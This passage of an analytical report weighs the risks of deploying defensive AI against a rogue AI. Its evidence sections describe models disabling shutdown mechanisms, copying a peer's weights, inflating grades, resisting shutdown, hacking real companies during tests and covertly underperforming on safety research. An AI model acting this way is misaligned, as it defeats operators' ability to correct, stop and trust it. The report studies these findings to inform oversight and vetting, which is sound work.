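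*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and found similar ones after training models on bad advice about health, law and car repairs. Using reinforcement learning to reward bad answers also produced misalignment, which was substantially worse in models without safety training. This is a concern for a hunter/killer AI because its developers would have to remove safeguards before teaching it to attack. In OpenAI's tests, rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not make the model broadly misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), an independent study, found broader misalignment after a model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

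Researchers dispute how common the problem is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and only two of the 12 became misaligned consistently. They also point out that the original team's rate of 20% came from eight questions picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned the task. Stopping training early avoided it in five of the seven cases where it appeared, while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

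Early stopping is useful, but the rest of this evidence suggests that a strong defender may be more prone to misalignment. The two models that consistently became misaligned had 235 billion and 671 billion weights, and no smaller model consistently did. A defender able to match a leading rogue AI would probably be a large model too.

A fairer objection is that a hunter would break into computers on its operators' orders, whereas the insecure code deceived the people who had asked for help. Betley's team tested something similar by having users in the training examples ask for insecure code for teaching purposes, and found no broad misalignment. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later reported significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the same training when the test questions resembled the training prompts. Permission therefore seems to reduce the problem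 without removing it.

Repairing the model afterwards may only hide the fault. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment completely with 200 harmless examples. *Conditional misalignment* tested repair with up to 10,000 harmless examples, after which the models passed the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from programming. Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as computer code.

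A hunter's misalignment could be triggered by the conditions of its work, such as being on a hostile computer with software to exploit. It could then pass every test made up of ordinary questions. Developers can lower the risk by telling the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in that setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* found that this reduced misalignment after reinforcement learning, though *Conditional misalignment* shows that prompts resembling the inoculation can still trigger some misalignment. The best test of a hunter would therefore be a realistic hunt on an isolated network.

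### Whether a model would act against another model

Even a well-behaved defender might be reluctant to shut down another AI. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn 2026, *Fortune*) describes an experiment in which computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven leading models office tasks at a fictional AI company. In one task, a model had to grade another model's work, knowing that a low score would lead to the other's shutdown. In another, it managed files on a server that held the other model's weights. The researchers did not instruct it to protect the other model.

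All seven models did so at significant rates. Some models inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights to another server. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with that model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. An open refusal would be much less dangerous in a defender, because its operators would know they needed another tool.

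*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, supports the main finding but not all the numbers. The replicators ran each condition 50 times on five of the models. Results for two models were within ten percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original team told the replicators that its own rerun of that model also gave different values, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

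The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against the idea that AIs are especially loyal to each other, which underlies the fear that a defending AI would side with the rogue AI. The models may instead have learned to avoid harming colleagues of any kind. In one family of Qwen models, larger versions generally protected their peers less, though the decline was uneven and other families may differ.

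Unlike a real rogue AI, the other model in these experiments had usually done nothing worse than poor work, and models protected it less when their past dealings had been hostile. A defender told that its target was attacking hospitals might not hesitate. However, all seven models gave some protection even to an uncooperative peer, and a rogue AI could try to look like a wronged colleague. It would be prudent to have the defender find the rogue AI's copies and an ordinary program delete them.

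### Whether a defender would let people switch it off

A defender that resisted shutdown would have one of the defects that define a rogue AI. In the best-known test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

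Instructing the models to allow shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%.

The philosopher Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence that a catastrophic AI would be hard to turn off. It is one study of one task that involved no serious harm. Only one of the 13 models kept resisting after a plain instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind also removed the resistance entirely in three leading models by telling them exactly how to allow the shutdown, or by explaining the reason for it. The models may have been trying to finish their maths problems rather than to survive.

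That explanation is less reassuring for a defending AI, which would also have a task to finish. In earlier experiments, models had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to Kahn, another Google DeepMind team found in March 2026 that such behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and the team noted that businesses hardly ever write such prompts. Officials facing a rogue AI might well write them, telling the defender that lives depended on its success. They would do better to leave out that language and state plainly when the defender must stop.

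An AI may also behave differently when it knows of another AI. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer, and in 1% when it did not. A defender running as thousands of cooperating copies would have many peers, so testing one copy alone could miss this behavior.

### What the 2026 incidents add

Within a few months in 2026, models from four companies broke into real systems during tests. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9. CNN reported a Meta case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's model had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

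The similarity suggests a shared defect, possibly the recklessness that Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company reports that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. A defending AI with the same recklessness might attack an innocent company's servers after mistaking them for the rogue AI's.

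But similar tests can produce similar failures. These companies were all measuring how well their models could hack, and at Anthropic human error had given the model a way out. The incidents also came to light close together partly because OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. That four companies' models went wrong in similar circumstances is moderate evidence of a common tendency, but weak evidence about how those models would behave elsewhere.

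Another fault appeared in one OpenAI model but not in an earlier one. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched programming tasks, it completed over a third fewer of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research than when it was framed as making AI more capable. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, showed essentially no gap. A defending AI with this fault might search for a rogue AI less thoroughly than it could, and to its operators the rogue AI would just seem hard to find.

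Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Two models from one company can differ far more than models from rival companies, so people choosing a defender should compare measured behaviour rather than rely on the developer's name. A low rate doesn't prove that a model behaves well, since it may recognise a test, but a rate of 62.8% is reason enough to reject a model.

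### How much one failure should count against the next model

An example with invented numbers shows how much a rogue AI should raise suspicion of the AIs that might be used to fight it. Suppose people think a training method is equally likely to be sound, in which case 1% of the models it produces fail, or unsound, in which case 50% do. Before any model has failed, the next model's risk of failing is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50%, or 25.5%.

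Suppose a method of building AI models is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each model built with it has a 1% chance of going rogue if the method is sound and a 50% chance if it is unsound. The chance that the method is sound and a given model goes rogue is 0.5 × 1%, or 0.5%. The chance that the method is unsound and the model goes rogue is 0.5 × 50%, or 25%. If one model does go rogue, the probability that the method is unsound is therefore 25 ÷ 25.5, or about 98%. The risk that another model built the same way will go rogue is then 0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 1%, or about 49%.

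If the defender came from a completely unrelated method, the failure would be no evidence about it, and its risk would stay at 25.5%. In practice, people might not know how much the two methods had in common. If there were an even chance that they were the same for this purpose, the risk would be about 37%, halfway between the figures for the same method and an unrelated one. The table also includes a case in which ten earlier models from the defender's method had all behaved well.

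| How the developer built the defender | Risk with no earlier record | Risk if ten earlier models behaved well |
|---|---|---|
| Same method as the rogue AI | 49% | 3.5% |
| Unrelated method | 25.5% | 1% |

Choosing a defender made by a different method from the rogue AI's roughly halves the risk when there is no track record, but a good track record lowers it much more. If half of a method's models failed, ten good results in a row would be very unlikely, so they are strong evidence that the method is sound. Even the rogue AI's own method looks fairly safe if ten of its eleven models behaved well. A model without a track record is therefore a poor choice of defender if its only advantage is that it was made by a different method.

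How well several defenders can check one another also depends on how they were made. If two were made with the same method as the rogue AI and neither had a track record, the chance that both would fail is about 25%. If they were made with two methods unrelated to each other and to the rogue AI's, the chance is 6.5%.

The record counts for this much only if each of the ten models had a real chance to fail. If a defect shows up in ordinary work only one time in ten because it needs an unusual trigger, such as a hostile network, ten good results are likely even with an unsound method. The risk for a defender built by an unrelated method then falls only from 25.5% to about 19%.

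## What haste does to testing and judgement

A defending AI needs time to build a good track record, and in an emergency officials would be under pressure to use it without one. Nobody has yet rushed an AI into use against a rogue one, but people have rushed other defences, and investigations have shown which checks failed.

### A vaccine licensed in a day

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers grew in bulk and treated with formaldehyde so that it could no longer infect anyone. On April 12, 1955, the US government declared the vaccine safe and licensed it. By April 25 there were reports of polio linked to the vaccine. Two days later Cutter Laboratories, one of six approved manufacturers, recalled its doses, according to DocsTeach, a teaching website of the US National Archives. The surgeon general halted all polio vaccination on May 8.

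Some of Cutter's doses contained live virus. They caused 220,000 infections, paralysed 164 people and killed 10, according to *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines*, though other accounts give slightly different figures. Roos, writing for History.com, describes vaccinated children infecting their families and friends, and a mother in Idaho who died after apparently catching polio from her vaccinated children.

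The disaster happened because the makers did not fully understand their manufacturing process, according to Treanor's (2006) *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the subject. Proteins in the vaccine had clumped together, and the formaldehyde did not kill all the virus. The Swedish researcher Sven Gard had already presented evidence that Salk's procedure was ineffective, but Salk did not change it. Regulators could not check every dose and relied on the manufacturers' tests, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. A second company, Wyeth, was responsible for 37 further cases, and the report on them stayed confidential.

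Cutter's batches had passed the mandatory safety tests, but such tests can miss rare contamination. In a hypothetical case where one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, a laboratory that tests 100 doses has a 90% chance of finding none. A batch of 100,000 would still contain about 100 dangerous doses.

Haste caused harm because the vaccine went out widely within two weeks, before anyone had followed up Gard's warning or seen how the first recipients fared. Licensing the vaccine in one day did not create the fault, and a few more weeks of the same tests might not have found it.

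This comparison holds well for faults that appear rarely. A defender that misbehaves in one run out of 1,000 could easily pass 100 trials, and a government might then run 10,000 copies of it. The reliance on manufacturers also has an equivalent, because in a crisis the developer might be the only organisation that had tested the model. A faulty AI could be worse than a faulty vaccine in one respect, because a defender spread over many machines might be harder to withdraw than a vaccine that nurses can stop using.

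### Patriot missiles and the decision to fire

The American army had used Patriot air-defence missiles for years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so the haste there was in the decisions to fire. Early on March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. On April 2 Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. Three airmen died in the two incidents. The system had classified one aircraft as an incoming ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars.

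The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, identified several causes. The radio system that lets aircraft identify themselves as friendly worked very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Batteries also received little information from other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". The Patriot was largely automatic, and the army had trained crews to trust the software.

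Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft, according to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). According to the British findings, as reported by The Register (2004), the troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado.

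Automatic operation made sense against a heavy missile attack. The Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, so even a low error rate could produce several mistakes. The Patriots mistook friendly aircraft for missiles about once per 20,000 missions, which on these figures made two of their eleven targets friendly.

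A hunter/killer AI would face the same problem on a larger scale. If it searched 10 million computers for 1,000 copies of a rogue AI and wrongly identified one clean machine in 10,000 as infected, it would wipe about as many clean machines as infected ones. A trial on 500 clean machines would probably produce no mistakes, so it would not reveal this problem.

Defenders of computers can disconnect a suspicious machine at once and decide later whether to wipe it, whereas a Patriot crew could not take back a missile. But the Patriot crews had it easier in another respect, because the Iraqi missiles were not designed to make friendly aircraft look hostile. A rogue AI could plant its traces on a hospital's servers to make them look hostile.

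### An update that went to everyone

Security software has to change quickly because attackers' methods do. CrowdStrike therefore sends frequent updates to Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature introduced in February 2024. The feature was meant to compare 21 pieces of information with patterns that might indicate an attack, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm while the pattern for the 21st item was a "wildcard", which accepts anything, because the program did not need to look the item up. The July 19 update was the first to require a particular value for that item, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and crashed. Because Falcon runs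 inside the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

CrowdStrike had run tests, but all 12 of its automated test cases used the wildcard. A separate program that checked each update was written as if Falcon would supply 21 items, so it passed the faulty update. CrowdStrike had also run a stress test on March 5, and the four updates it released through the same feature by late April all worked. It did not use a staged rollout, in which a company sends an update to a few machines and watches them before sending it to the rest. The company added one afterwards and gave customers more control over when they receive updates. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

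Falcon is the closest of the historical comparisons, because it is defensive software that runs on other people's machines with deep access. Its four successful updates were weak evidence that it was safe, because none of them could have triggered the fault.

A staged rollout would catch some faults in a defending AI before they did much damage. If the AI crashed the first 1% of machines, people could stop the rollout before it reached the rest. A staged rollout is a weaker check on an AI that understands its situation, since a disloyal defender could behave well during the first stage and wait for wider access. The early stages would also let the rogue AI study the defender and prepare for it.

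### Why the Covid-19 vaccines could be fast

The Covid-19 vaccines are the usual example of speed that did not ruin safety. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and in December the British and American governments authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. Much of the work had been done before the disease appeared. Researchers had spent decades on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions to cells, and earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape, so developers could put a new sequence into an existing delivery system.

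Covid-19 vaccine developers also overlapped steps that companies usually take one after another. Manufacturers began making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments agreed to cover much of the cost if they didn't. But the developers still ran large trials. Pfizer and BioNTech recruited about 44,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. Of the 170 who fell ill with Covid-19 in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine.

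The same overlap could speed up testing of a defending AI. If tests of its skills took four days, attempts to provoke bad behaviour took ten and a trial on an isolated network took seven, doing them in turn would take 21 days, and doing them together would take ten. Some work would be wasted if the defender failed early, but that is a minor loss in an emergency.

Even so, large trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has only about an 18% chance of including even one case. Doctors identified a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, only after the vaccines were in wide use. A good trial also does not guarantee that every later batch will be safe. Salk's vaccine went through a trial in 1954, before Cutter's faulty doses reached the public.

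The comparison with vaccines fails most seriously over what a trial can measure. The vaccine researchers had only to count who fell ill, but AI models often recognise tests, and nobody can release a rogue AI to see whether the defender beats it. The idea of a ready platform carries over only in part, because changing a vaccine's genetic sequence leaves its delivery system unchanged, while retraining a model risks side effects like those that followed the insecure-code training. A government that needed a defender quickly would do better to change an existing model's instructions and tools than to retrain it.

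### A release that testing stopped

OpenAI showed in September 2026 that a developer can stop a model late in the process. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before the planned October launch because of internal test results, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

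Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's latest model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Earlier, after the Hugging Face attack, it had paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and it held back certain larger training runs until late August.

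Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra was easier than stopping a defending AI in a crisis would be. Testers could compare it with an earlier model and see that it had become worse, and customers could keep using the earlier one. The delay cost OpenAI money and perhaps let competitors gain ground, but no one was attacking hospitals while the company decided what to do.

The case also shows why the wrong model would be attractive in a crisis. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it was too willing to act without permission. It was also unusually good at working alone. Officials looking for a model to hunt a rogue AI through thousands of machines might see both traits as advantages.

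Stopping one faulty model does not prove that the tests catch everything. GPT-6 Astra went through an alignment evaluation that, according to OpenAI, could block a model even from internal use. OpenAI released the model in September and did not report until November that it had covertly underperformed on safety research. OpenAI released this faulty model even though it had weeks to spare and faced no emergency.

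### Why rivals might each deploy early

Several governments or companies might each have a defender that needed more testing, and have to decide whether to wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

In their model there are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

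If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is ε × se/μ. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they don't cut safety at all.

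The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, worked out from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk throughout, and at this value of μ so do more teams. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises it. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who can see a close rival has a reason to cut corners. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds a second, opposing effect, in which rivals who learn that they are far apart in capability compete less.

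In a rogue AI emergency, the shared threat should reduce enmity between countries, since almost any successful defence is better than losing. But the country whose AI defeated the rogue might end up with access to everyone's networks, and its rivals might fear that nearly as much as the rogue AI. They would then have a reason to deploy first, and each could tell itself that holding back would achieve nothing if the others went ahead.

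The model probably understates the danger in the case of defenders, because it counts only the winner's safety. A defender that came second would still be running on people's networks. If five countries each released one with a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all five were sound would be 59%.

Even allies who wanted to be careful could release a defender too early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the "unilateralist's curse" to AI development, meaning that when any one actor can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. If five governments each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that their defender was ready, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would release it too early.

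In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The game was simplified, and officials with advisers might be more careful. But OpenAI has planned for the same pressure, saying in 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

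A newer model gives more reason for hope. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) study two firms that share a risk of disaster, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their finding that a low risk sustains perpetual racing while a high one rules it out. A rogue AI attack would make the risk hard to ignore. But they also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace, which seems to contradict the 2013 result that ignorance is safest. The difference is probably that the teams in the older model never make agreements. Governments that wanted to wait together would need to know whether the others were waiting.

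### A rule for when to deploy

Leaving rivals aside, a single government would have to weigh the danger of its defender against the danger of fighting without one. Let a be the chance of permanent defeat with no defending AI, b the chance with a loyal one and c the chance with a disloyal one. If q is the probability that the defender is disloyal, deploying it gives a chance of defeat of (1 − q) × b + q × c. That is lower than a whenever

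q < (a − b) / (c − b).

The following numbers are invented. Let b be 0.10 and c be 0.80. Let q start at 0.49, the figure reached earlier for a defender that has no track record and was built by the same method as the rogue AI. Suppose q halves with every three weeks of vetting.

In a slow emergency, a is 0.40, and each week of waiting adds 0.02 to the chance of defeat. The limit for q is 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43, so a defender with q at 0.49 is too risky to release. Deploying it at once would give a 0.44 chance of defeat, compared with 0.40 if it were never deployed. Six weeks of vetting lowers q to about 0.12. The chance of defeat is then 0.31, with 0.19 from the fight and 0.12 from the delay.

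In a fast emergency, a is 0.90, and each week of waiting adds 0.10. The formula then gives a limit above 1, so any defender is better than none, even one that is certain to be disloyal.

| When people deploy | q | Chance of defeat, slow emergency | Chance of defeat, fast emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| After 1 week | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| After 3 weeks | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
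| After 6 weeks | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Never | – | 0.40 | 0.90 |

In the slow emergency, the best time to stop vetting is after about six weeks, when another week would remove no more risk than the delay adds. Continuing through a ninth week would leave people slightly worse off, at 0.32.

The danger of having no defender is a poor guide to whether people should hurry. If a stays at 0.90 but each week of waiting adds only 0.02, vetting for six weeks again gives a risk of 0.31, against 0.44 for deploying at once. A high a means that people should deploy a defender eventually, while the risk that each week of waiting adds determines when. With these numbers, the first weeks of vetting remove at most about 0.08 of risk a week, so waiting is worthwhile only if it adds less than that. Officials who heard that defeat was 90% likely might release a defender that night even though they had time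 to test it for a month.

Containment can reduce the weekly harm. If cutting the rogue AI's connections lowered it from 0.10 to 0.02 in the fast emergency, vetting for six weeks would again be the best choice, though the calculation leaves out the harm the shutdown itself would do.

### Where the rule could mislead

The weakest assumption is that vetting halves q every three weeks. The tests might instead pass every loyal defender but catch only 10% of disloyal ones, because the others recognise the tests or have a fault that needs a rare trigger. A pass would then lower q only from 0.49 to about 0.46, and repeating the same tests would not lower it further. In the slow emergency, deploying after six weeks would give a 0.54 chance of defeat, which is worse than deploying at once or never deploying. The officials would believe the chance of defeat was 0.31.

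Officials need to know how often the tests catch the kinds of faults they fear, not just how long a defender has been in testing. A developer can estimate this beforehand by planting such faults in models and seeing whether the testers find them. The estimate might be too high, since a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

The example also assumes that vetting always ends with a defender people can use. If the lower q came only from rejecting bad candidates, tests good enough to bring it down to 0.12 would reject the defender about 42% of the time. Without a replacement, people would then face the 0.40 chance of defeat that comes with having no defender. Averaged over both outcomes, the chance of defeat after six weeks of vetting would be about 0.35, which is higher than 0.31 but still better than the other choices. Having a second candidate could therefore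 matter as much as having more time.

Nobody would know a, b or c in a real attack. The value of c is particularly easy to get wrong, because it depends on what a disloyal defender would do with its access. If such a defender made defeat certain, the limit on q in the slow emergency would drop from 0.43 to 0.33. Restricting the defender's access would lower c, but might also raise b by making a loyal defender less effective.

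The rule divides defenders into loyal and disloyal, and the historical failures fit neither category. Cutter's vaccine and CrowdStrike's update had no aims of their own, and the Patriots were doing the task they were built for. A loyal defender could fail in all of these ways, and a sensible estimate of b would include the damage. The rule also counts only permanent defeat as failure, so a defender that saved the world's networks but wiped the records of a hundred hospitals would count as a complete success.

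Finally, people could release a defender in stages, letting it read logs on the first day, quarantine machines in the second week and delete files only after that, with more vetting between the steps. Each step would have its own a, b and c, and the early steps would pass the rule easily because a disloyal log reader can do relatively little harm. The last step would still be a hard decision. People would have some evidence from the real emergency by then, but a disloyal defender would have had every reason to make that evidence look good.

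## Preparing and vetting defensive AI before a crisis

Before any rogue AI exists, people can do much of the vetting that a defending AI needs. In the earlier example of a fast emergency, deploying an untested defender at once gave a 0.44 chance of defeat, and stopping to vet it for six weeks raised that to 0.79. If people had done the six weeks of vetting beforehand, they could have deployed at once with a 0.19 chance of defeat.

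Preparing early also lets people test several kinds of defender, learn each one's weaknesses, and choose once they know what they are fighting, so they don't have to decide in advance how capable the defender must be. Hugging Face came to favour preparation after looking for a usable model during an attack. Players in RAND's exercise, who imagined a much worse attack, also thought capabilities built before the crisis were crucial.

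### What a reserve would contain

A reserve is a small set of defending AIs that are tested, restricted and ready to run. A government agency could keep one for hospitals, power companies and water utilities.

The agency would hold at least two models, built by different developers on different base models, because a model related to the rogue AI is more likely to share its faults. It would run them on its own machines, since a commercial provider might refuse the work or go down in the attack. It would keep the machines at two or three sites with their own generators, and each site would stay offline until an officer connected it to the internet. A standby contract with a data centre could supply more chips, because few agencies could afford to leave thousands of them idle.

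Each model would come with a short record of its limits. For example, the model might flag one harmless log entry in 100,000, miss transfers that take more than a day, and have once deleted a file that it had permission only to read. The record could also cover two criteria from *AI-IRS*, a framework for AI incidents from Japan's AI Safety Institute. These are observability, meaning whether people can see what the system is doing, and controllability, meaning whether they can contain it. Operators who can't see what went wrong may shut down far more than they need to.

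The agency would name the officers who may start each model, and their deputies. It would also set up the models' accounts on the hospitals' networks in advance and leave them switched off. An officer could switch an account on for 24 hours at a time. Each model would have a retirement date, after which it could no longer use the accounts.

In a drill, the agency might release a harmless agent on a copy of a hospital's network, phone the on-call officer at an unannounced hour, and time how long it takes for the defensive model to start reading logs. Many of the problems exposed would have nothing to do with AI, such as an expired password or an officer who has changed jobs. Generous and colleagues, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, want a computer with no outside connections for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions, which could also be used for drills. They also call for dedicated teams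 and prepositioned resources in case a malicious AI escapes human control, and expect this to require legislation.

### What RAND's players wanted when they had no plan

RAND ran its two-hour Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

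In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the attackers turned out to be autonomous AI agents, which were now spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories. They had no known motives and did not communicate.

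The players' choices depended mostly on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, which would be very hard to arrange while mobilising against China. Fear of further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive action, so they could not comfortably wait for certainty. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

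Attribution would therefore be a good first job for a reserve, and it requires only read access. Using models from two developers would help. Suppose officials think a foreign state and a rogue AI are equally likely culprits, and each model identifies the right one 90% of the time. If one model points to a rogue AI, the probability that a rogue AI is responsible rises to 90%. If a second model agrees, the probability rises to almost 99% if its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, but stays at 90% if it makes the same mistakes. Their agreement would also be misleading if a forged clue fooled both models.

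In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI. They asked for a playbook for developing and deploying it quickly, but this would bring back the problems of haste unless much of the testing was done before a crisis. They also wanted rules of engagement for this kind of opponent. They wanted to be able to counterattack but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

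The exercise is good evidence of what officials would want in a crisis, but the players had no defending AI, so it did not test one. RAND's researchers also set the second turn after the agents had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Players might have asked for different things in a scenario that began a few hours after an escape. The researchers plan further runs in which players might be able to attribute the attack quickly, or have ready-made playbooks to criticise. They could also give the players a vetted defender with a known error rate and see which of them would use it.

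### Plans, guidance and tools

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, is one of two response plans that appeared in 2025. It covers cases in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain a general-purpose AI, a broader category than a rogue AI that resists. Gruetzemacher describes the report's emphasis as organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties. A reserve of defensive AI would need both, but an agency would still have to determine which model to trust.

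Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published the *Loss of Control Playbook*. Gruetzemacher considers it thorough and more specific than earlier plans. Stix and colleagues grade incidents by how severe and how lasting they are. They mainly recommend preventing incidents by limiting where people deploy AI systems, what the systems can do there and what permissions they have. The same advice applies to a defending AI. An AI that reads logs could follow it easily, but a hunter/killer AI could not, because its job is to enter systems without permission.

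The most detailed official advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by three US agencies: the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks. It consists of ten voluntary practices, grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, so the term includes present-day systems.

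NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents only the access a task needs, run them on single-use infrastructure, and let them reach only approved network addresses. The agencies also advise developers to watch for channels through which an agent could copy its weights, build ways to stop agents quickly, run drills, and bring in outside auditors. Their advice to validate monitors and secure them against tampering applies directly to defensive AI.

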